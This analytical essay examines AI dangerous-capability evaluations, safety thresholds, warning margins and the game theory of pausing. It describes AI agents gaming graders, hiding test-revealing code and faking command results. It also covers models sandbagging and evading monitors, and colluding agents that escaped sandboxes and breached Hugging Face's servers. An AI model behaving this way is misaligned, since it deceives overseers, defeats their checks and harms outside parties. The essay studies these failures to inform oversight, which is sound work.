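It would be easy to conclude that the models gave novices no help. Whether the trial supports this depends on its statistical power, which is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The difference between the groups should then be about 0.066, but it would vary by chance from one trial to the next. Its standard error, which measures that variation, is

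√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048.

The true difference is therefore about 1.37 standard errors. Under the usual two-sided test, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference would have to exceed the true one by at least 0.59 standard errors, which happens by chance about 28 percent of the time. So a trial of this size would miss a real doubling in roughly seven cases out of ten.

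The power depends slightly on the method. It is about 29 percent under the trial's one-sided Fisher's exact test, which looks only for improvement and suits small counts. Hong and colleagues report 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73 percent for a tripling. They had planned for 90 percent power, expecting the success rate to rise from 18.8 percent without AI to 40.4 percent with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The work turned out to be much harder than they or their expert advisers had expected. By the same simple calculation, they would have needed about 320 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

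The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial's data fit anything from a large hindrance to a bit more than a doubling, but not a fivefold increase. The other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks gave a likely improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned.

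The results also can't show whether a threshold on absolute success was crossed. Karnofsky's tripwire was a chance of more than 10 percent that a novice succeeds. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the 95 percent range for the success rate with AI is about 2 to 13 percent, which includes his threshold. The comparison is also loose, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. A determined attacker, on the other hand, might have more time and use the models better than the AI group, 40 percent of whom never uploaded an image for a model to look at.

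The trial also suggests that the cheaper written tests can overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the lab. Models that had beaten experts on written biology questions were of limited use to beginners doing lab work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

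### How "cannot rule out" replaced "has shown"

If tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to act as if the capability were present.

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it turned them on anyway. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it could not "clearly rule out" the risk. For the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had been able to conclude that the safeguards weren't necessary. It reserved the right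 to remove them from Opus 4 if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI did the same in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer. A model met the threshold for a High rating in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but applied the rating as a precaution. OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5. More than a year later, it was still applying the High rating as a precaution, this time to Astra, and said that further laboratory studies might change its mind.

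Requiring a developer to act until it can exclude a danger is good for safety, because it gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. If it had to act only after a test had shown the danger, weak tests would work in its favour, since they seldom show anything. Acting early also lets the developer try out its safeguards before anyone badly needs them. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to use them as an example for other developers.

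The later trial also supports it. Participants had Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, so the trial tested some of the models that had triggered the precautions. Eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people still did not settle the question, so a developer that waited for proof would have waited a long time.

But the threshold became harder to interpret, because it now depends partly on how much the testers know, not just on what the model can do. An outsider who sees a High rating can't tell whether OpenAI has strong evidence of danger or merely lacks evidence of safety. And since nobody can rule out a danger completely, somebody has to decide how much doubt justifies a High rating, although a threshold was supposed to reduce that kind of judgement.

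It is also unclear whether developers will be as cautious when caution is expensive. Anthropic reported that its new filters added only moderately to the cost of running the model, but a pause would cost far more. OpenAI's next biology level, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it would require safeguards during development as well as release. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for this level, three of them new. Astra fell short on all four, narrowly on one, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI describes the passing scores as preliminary and hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to choose them.

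The conclusion may well be right, since Astra did little or no better than its predecessor on some of these tests. But it rests on a different standard of proof. OpenAI writes in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and Astra that its evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, as with Astra's cyber rating, but it can't show that a model hasn't. So a reader should check which rule a developer applies at each level, and be suspicious if it changes from "cannot rule out" to "has not shown" at the level where the consequences become burdensome for the developer.

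### Three measurements of one model

Scoring rules can matter as much as the test. METR measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

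METR could treat these attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and none of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts removes most of the evidence about the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle range exceeds five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the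 lowest figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. METR had been able to give an estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is reasonable, but a trend is least reliable when a model's ability jumps suddenly, and catching such jumps is one of the main purposes of a threshold test. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, said that the review had not changed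 its conclusions, and asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This is often harmless in a test of ability. A model that recognizes a chemistry exam still has to answer the questions, and if it tries harder because of the exam, its score will be closer to the best it can do. Evaluation awareness makes the result misleading only if the model deliberately does worse than it could.

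Testers can respond to that worry by training the model further on the task, rewarding it for success, and comparing its scores before and after. A model that already has the ability should improve quickly, because the training only has to bring it out.

Further training works best when the tester has correct answers or a reliable way to score attempts. For the most dangerous tasks neither may exist, since nobody should carry out the real task to check. The tester then has to train on a proxy, and the result again depends on whether the proxy is valid. A model that understood the purpose of the training might also keep failing deliberately, leaving no successes to reward. If the score stays low, the tester can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training was too weak to reveal it. A low score after further training therefore makes hidden ability less likely but doesn't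 rule it out.

The problem is deeper for tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what a model will do when it could misbehave. A model that recognizes the test may behave differently. Further training doesn't help, because a model trained to misbehave no longer shows what the original would have done. This matters because some safeguards promised in if-then commitments depend on evidence that a model has no dangerous goals, and that evidence comes largely from observing its behaviour.

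The published rates have risen with recent OpenAI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, searched Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model thought it was in a test. OpenAI reports the results along with a separate experiment of its own. In that experiment, it replayed its employees' past coding tasks with a new model in place of the original.

| Test | Model | Runs with expressed awareness |
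|---|---|---|
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The two experiments are not comparable because Apollo's scenarios are artificial and OpenAI's come from real work. The rate was 0.76 percent in the original coding sessions, which came from a mix of models. The rates count only what the models wrote down, so they probably understate how often a model recognized the test.

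Astra behaved well in most of these tests. In one of Apollo's scenarios, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had three days to test it. In about 54,000 tasks replayed by OpenAI, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53 percent. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent. This is the best evidence that the improvement is real, though OpenAI couldn't remove cases in which a model recognized the test and didn't mention it.

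Awareness of being tested also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. The result is less alarming if the model attacks only what it correctly believes to be simulated. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

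### The loss of a way to check

Testers have relied heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo used this reasoning to measure awareness. It could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on awareness because Apollo had no access to the older model's reasoning. A grader who can read the reasoning can also better tell an honest failure from a deliberate one.

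This check became weaker with Astra. OpenAI found that the model writes less reasoning and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. OpenAI also reported that Astra could underperform on tests and evade some monitors when instructed to. The company said it would probably be unable to catch such underperformance reliably.

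The loss is limited. Most of the difference disappears when Astra reasons at length, so the written record is still useful for tasks that need long reasoning. Monitors given only its actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that the model can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text.

The cause is in dispute. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and it does not blame the model's architecture. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, questions this account and suggests that the cause may be "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes. If the commentary is right, later models with the same design may be even harder to monitor.

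In June, METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch that, it would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released in September, misbehaved less and was harder to monitor. Either better training or learning to avoid detection could explain the drop in observed misbehavior, and the tests available in September could not fully separate the two explanations.

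OpenAI responded with something close to a new if-then commitment. It will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI had not said what the limit was when it published the system card.

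## How to check whether the warning comes early enough

A test that finds a dangerous capability on the day a model acquires it is too late if the developer has not yet built the safeguards. Developers therefore set a warning level below the dangerous level, test whether a model has reached it, and count on having time to build them before a model reaches the dangerous level.

Barnett and Thiergart call the ability at the warning level a precursor capability. The precursor has to be necessary for a model to become dangerous, and it has to appear before the dangerous capability does. The gap between the two also has to be wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for evaluators to catch a model in between.

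It is fairly safe to assume that some abilities will appear before others. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody understands how abilities arise in models well enough to justify such an ordering rigorously. A precursor and a dangerous capability might arrive together because both depend on some third ability. A model might also go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale.

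Karnofsky's way of designing tests helps with the first assumption. Evaluators start from the limit eval and look for tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass first. If they choose well, a model that fails one of these tests can't pass the limit eval, so the precursor is necessary. This doesn't show how long the gap between passing the two would be, and it might be only a month.

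Evaluators need a forecast to estimate the gap. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators would have to track everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, architecture, data quality and training methods. They would also need a record of accurate forecasts before anyone should trust the next one, and there may not be many generations of models left to build it.

### How often Anthropic promised to test

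How long the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, it doubles about every 115 days and the margin lasts about 298 days. If tests came only at fourfold increases, as many as 230 of those days could pass before the next test, leaving about 67 days to decide what to do and build the safeguards. The policy also called for tests every three months, which would leave roughly 200 days.

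In October 2024, Anthropic changed the schedule to require a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment sooner. At the growth rate in the example, a six-month wait would use up 183 of the 298 days provided by the sixfold margin, which Anthropic had stopped promising.

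The same version did contain a good warning level for automated AI research. Anthropic would test whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it couldn't, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the more dangerous ability. The company aimed to start on its ASL-3 security early enough to have it in place, or nearly so, by the time a model could do these tasks.

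In version 3, the regular deadline is for Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months. But in version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It also suggests that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds below the one for automated research. Until Anthropic names the tests, an outsider can't work out how far below the dangerous level a warning would come.

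### The condition for finishing without a pause

Suppose that a capability doubles every T days and that the dangerous level is B times the warning level. A model needs log2(B) doublings to get from one to the other, so

warning time = T × log2(B).

In the worst case, a model crosses the warning level just after a test. The developer then waits a whole testing interval, I, for the next test. It takes D days to test the model and decide what to do, and S days to build the safeguards. It can finish without a pause only if

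T × log2(B) ≥ I + D + S.

If the warning comes too late, the pause needs to last as long as the shortfall. It also has to stop the capability from growing, so a developer that delays a release but continues training gains no time.

For example, suppose the dangerous level is four times the warning level, the developer runs tests every 90 days, testing and deciding take 30 days, and building the safeguards takes 120 days. The developer needs 90 + 30 + 120 = 240 days. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the warning time is twice the doubling time.

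| Doubling time | Warning time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 178 days | Pause of 62 days needed |
| 122 days | 244 days | 4 days to spare |
| 207 days | 414 days | 174 days to spare |

The values of B, I, D and S are illustrative. The doubling times are based on METR's time horizon for software tasks. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months, or 122 days. The 207 days come from METR's older estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The time horizon is only a stand-in for a dangerous capability. A model's ability to coach a novice through making a weapon may grow much faster or slower than its ability to write software, and may not double at a steady rate.

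Four days to spare is very little, given that Anthropic once ran a round of tests three days late. Testing every 180 days would raise the requirement from 240 days to 330, and the developer would then need an 86-day pause even at the middle doubling time.

At the fastest rate, the developer could avoid its 62-day pause by testing every 28 days, by having about half the work on the safeguards done before the alarm, or by setting the alarm lower. If nobody can count on a pause, B has to be at least 2^(240/89), or about 6.5, but a B of about 5.1 is enough if the developer will reliably pause for 30 days.

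With an earlier alarm, the developer has to pay for safeguards while its models are further from being dangerous. This expense is a reason to want a dependable pause as well as an early alarm. Anthropic has since given up both its fixed margin and its general pause pledge.

### Whether progress is steady enough

The formula assumes that capability grows at a constant rate, but the growth of METR's time horizon has sped up. A developer that planned around the 207-day doubling time would expect 414 days of warning and get only 178 if the doubling time fell to 89 days. Frequent tests can detect such a speedup because capability still passes through the intermediate levels when it grows faster.

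It is harder to tell whether there have also been sudden jumps. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol about seven months later, METR's time horizon estimate rose from 162 minutes to 11.3 hours under its usual scoring rule. That is slightly more than two doublings, at about 100 days each, which fits the recent trend. If METR discards the attempts with cheating, the horizon grew 26-fold, doubling about every 45 days. At that rate, a fourfold gap would last only 90 days, which is the whole testing interval in the example. Two models can't establish a rate, especially when both estimates have wide uncertainty and METR updated its tasks in between, but these measurements don't rule out a jump.

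Astra, the next OpenAI model, provides better evidence that single abilities can jump. Without written reasoning, it could solve math problems that take a person more than seven times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could solve, although it may have seen some of the problems before. If a dangerous ability grew that much, a developer with a fourfold margin might find one model just below the warning level and the next well past the dangerous level. The developer would have to test unfinished versions during training to have a chance of catching the change. On some of OpenAI's hardest biology tests, however, Astra did little or no better than its predecessor.

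Even when capabilities grow gradually, a developer can quickly lose confidence that its models don't need stronger safeguards. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but three months later it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It avoided a delay because it had already built the safeguards.

Overall progress in these two years looks fast but fairly regular, while progress in particular abilities looks much less regular. Because a capability threshold concerns a particular ability, the margin below it has to cover the largest gain a model might make in that ability between tests, which can be several times the average gain.

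### The Hugging Face incident

Many commitments require safeguards before a developer releases a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as agents, copies that use software tools to work through a task on their own. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no open access to the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the most the models could do. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The main model was an internal research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.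 OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a few employees used it.

OpenAI let its agents fetch software through Artifactory, a package store on its own network. The first sign came on April 20, when agents wrote a file there for the first time. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using Artifactory as a message board.

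On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory. OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the system, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By then, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how important the agents' messages were.

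Agents were back on the internet on July 8. They had found another flaw and built a new message board out of folder names. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, count about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the "flags", the pieces of secret data that prove success. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the scorer. One agent gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks because the results would help the group.

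On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed the credentials of Hugging Face's own servers, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents joined in, running code on 41 server workers and downloading four private code repositories.

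Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. An unrelated alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found that its own agents were probably responsible.

The two reports differ on the agents' goals. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that they were more focused on learning how the scorer worked, which makes sense if many of them already believed their tasks had no solution. The reports also differ on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. METR found faked command results, all small-scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined.

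METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

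### What the incident says about warning time

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The first note had appeared on the message board 60 days before that, an internal team had noticed the board about 46 days before, and the security alert had come 14 days before. OpenAI had warning time but lost it during testing and deciding, the stage labeled D in the formula. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

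OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That warning helps only if someone then stops the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which is far stricter than the judgement its on-call staff made in June.

When OpenAI reviewed old training records, it also found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common as training went on. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded some of this behavior. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but it exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as common, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply, so anyone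 tracking only the number of messages would have seen little change.

Testing one agent at a time would have missed part of the danger. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though it cautions that this is hard to establish without more experiments. A developer that sets its margin by what one agent can do might lose much of it by running a thousand agents that find a way to communicate.

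OpenAI's usual protections might have prevented the attack. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software setup from its products. But those protections were for customers, and the agents were being tested. A promise to add safeguards before release would never have applied to the main model. OpenAI promises safeguards during development for a model at its Critical level, but it has to run tests like ExploitGym to find out whether a model's hacking ability has reached that level.

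One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether it will be, but the possibility is a good reason not to count on a similar warning before every danger.

### Theft and internal use

Someone who steals a model's weights, even before its release, can keep improving the model, so a pause by the developer then adds no warning time. In 2024, Anthropic tried to leave some margin for the possibility that someone would steal a model in the months after its test and make it more capable, but said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

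Security therefore has to be ready before the dangerous model exists. Karnofsky warns that strong protection for model weights may take a lot of advance planning, so a developer that waits for the warning to start could easily run out of time.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a company's algorithms and build a dangerous model even if the company never builds one. Westover compares a plan to block only dangerous deployments to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than the driver expected. Such a plan also gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which their models might misbehave, since a bad result could stop them. Westover concludes that AI development should slow down now, but grants that poor security alone doesn't settle the matter, because more capable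 models might help companies secure their systems, which would be a reason to pause later.

A model can also do harm while only its developer uses it. Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies might have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It also notes that internal tools are less restricted than products. Yet according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic has to cover an internal model in its Risk Reports only once it has determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

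Internal use can shorten the warning time even if the model behaves perfectly, because a model that speeds up AI research brings the next model sooner. The developer with a 122-day doubling time had four days to spare. If its models double the pace of research once they are halfway to the dangerous level, the first doubling still takes 122 days, but the second takes 61. The warning time falls to 183 days, and the developer needs a 57-day pause that it did not expect when it set the alarm.

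## How to check whether a developer would gain or lose by pausing

When a warning comes too late, the developer has to either pause or carry on without adequate safeguards. It is more likely to keep its promise if pausing leaves it better off. Outsiders can't see a company's private calculations, but they can estimate what it would lose and gain by pausing, and how both depend on its rivals.

### What a pause costs

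A developer that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has, so it may lose little at first. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training and earns nothing from it. Either way, the serious losses start when a rival releases something better. According to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, every week of delay helps rivals win customers, investors and the best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer.

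Some of these losses can outlast the pause. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being first: a company can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. But it adds that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, developers would lose less by pausing than they fear.

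A one-month pause today puts a company about a month behind. If AI systems were doing all of a rival's research, the rival might make several months' progress in that month. So a pause would probably set a company back the most near the automated R&D threshold, the only one at which Anthropic still promises to delay.

The company may also lose influence over the rest of the industry by pausing. Amodei argues that a company is better able to get others to adopt good practices when it leads, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

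### What a pause buys, and why a lone pause buys less

A pause gives the developer time to finish its safeguards. But a catastrophe caused by a rival's model would hurt the developer too, and its own pause does little to prevent that. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by making the risk depend on how far the more capable of two firms is ahead of safety research. If the firm in second place pauses, the risk doesn't fall at all. If the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing only until the other firm catches up, so a leader with a three-month lead gains about three months.

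If both firms pause, the frontier does not advance during the pause. In this model, existing systems still pose some risk until safety research catches up with them.

### A game with two developers

A small game shows how these gains and losses combine. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to pause or continue. If there is a catastrophe, each loses C, whoever causes it. The numbers are illustrative.

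| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff without catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 20% | 50 each | 40 − 0.20C each |
| One pauses | 15% | 90 for the one that continues, 10 for the one that pauses | 76.5 − 0.15C and 8.5 − 0.15C |
| Both pause | 2% | 50 each | 49 − 0.02C each |

The expected payoff is the payoff without a catastrophe times the chance of avoiding one, minus C times the chance of a catastrophe. For example, when both continue, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2C.

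Suppose a developer knows that its rival will pause. It does better by pausing too if

49 − 0.02C > 76.5 − 0.15C, which means C > 27.5 / 0.13 ≈ 212.

If it knows that its rival will continue, it does better by pausing if

8.5 − 0.15C > 40 − 0.20C, which means C > 31.5 / 0.05 = 630.

These two boundaries divide the possible values of C into three ranges. The next table gives the expected payoffs for one value in each.

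| C | Both continue | Continues alone | Pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 61.5 | −6.5 | 47 |
| 400 | −40 | 16.5 | −51.5 | 41 |
| 700 | −100 | −28.5 | −96.5 | 35 |

When C is 100, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and end up with 20 each, although both would prefer the 47 from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for every C below about 212.

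When C is 400, each developer wants to do what the other does. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, because neither developer gains by being the only one to switch. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. When C is between 212 and 630, the developers need to trust each other more than they need different interests.

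When C is 700, each developer pauses even if its rival doesn't.

C includes only what the developer cares about. A company that saw a catastrophe only as the end of its own profits would have a C of about zero and would always continue. But a developer's executives presumably also care about their own lives and other people's. Askell and her coauthors point out that assuming companies care only about profit is a worst case, and that this assumption can become self-fulfilling.

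### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the example | Joint pause is stable above | Lone pause is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 212 | 630 |
| The lone continuer gets 70 and the lone pauser 30 | 81 | 290 |
| A lone pause cuts the risk only to 19% | 141 | 3,190 |
| A joint pause cuts the risk only to 10% | 630 | 630 |

Both boundaries are lower if a company gains less by racing ahead. If one company pausing alone hardly reduces the risk, almost no company will do it, but a joint pause can still be stable.

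The last change, which raises the joint-pause risk to 10 percent, might apply if a third developer never pauses. It eliminates the stag hunt, which exists only when the second pause cuts the risk by more than the first. In the original example, the first pause cuts the risk by 5 percentage points and the second by 13. After the change, each pause cuts it by 5.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. If the risk is 20 percent whether or not a developer pauses, its expected loss is 0.2C either way, where C is the loss from a catastrophe. C then cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the prize for being first. Tan also concludes that even a smaller disaster beforehand would not slow the race.

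This is right for a developer whose rival will continue regardless, but it doesn't show that a joint pause would break down. In the example, a joint pause is stable when C is above about 128, even if a lone pause achieves nothing. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival speeds up by default, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, the players choose before the race starts, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

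Other recent work also disputes that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states a "trust dilemma", because the assumptions that make superintelligent AI worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a newly built superintelligence is misaligned, W the value of winning and D the cost of doom. If the other side has paused, building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W > pD. A joint pause is therefore stable when

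p > W / (W + D).

A 10 percent risk of doom is enough for a developer to gain by pausing if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the risk has to exceed 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good. One commenter objected that decision-makers might value winning enormously if they expected it to save them from dying of old age.

This rule doesn't include how much a developer would lose by losing the race. Likewise, in the two-developer game, the lone pauser's payoff of 10 doesn't affect the lower boundary of 212. Fear of falling behind can't make a joint pause unstable if each developer is certain that the other will pause, but it does make each developer want more certainty about the other before pausing.

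### When the developers differ

Real developers differ in C and start level. Suppose one developer's C is 700 and its rival's is 150. The first pauses whatever happens, and the second continues and collects the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar outcome, which it calls "Subversion", in a model of two states with unequal capabilities. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. In this model, the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are nearly equal in capability. A reader therefore has to assess the closest rival as well as the developer that made the promise.

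The number of developers matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Similarly, in the two-developer game, when C is 210, both developers continue even though each expects a payoff of −2.

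### What a commitment can do in each range

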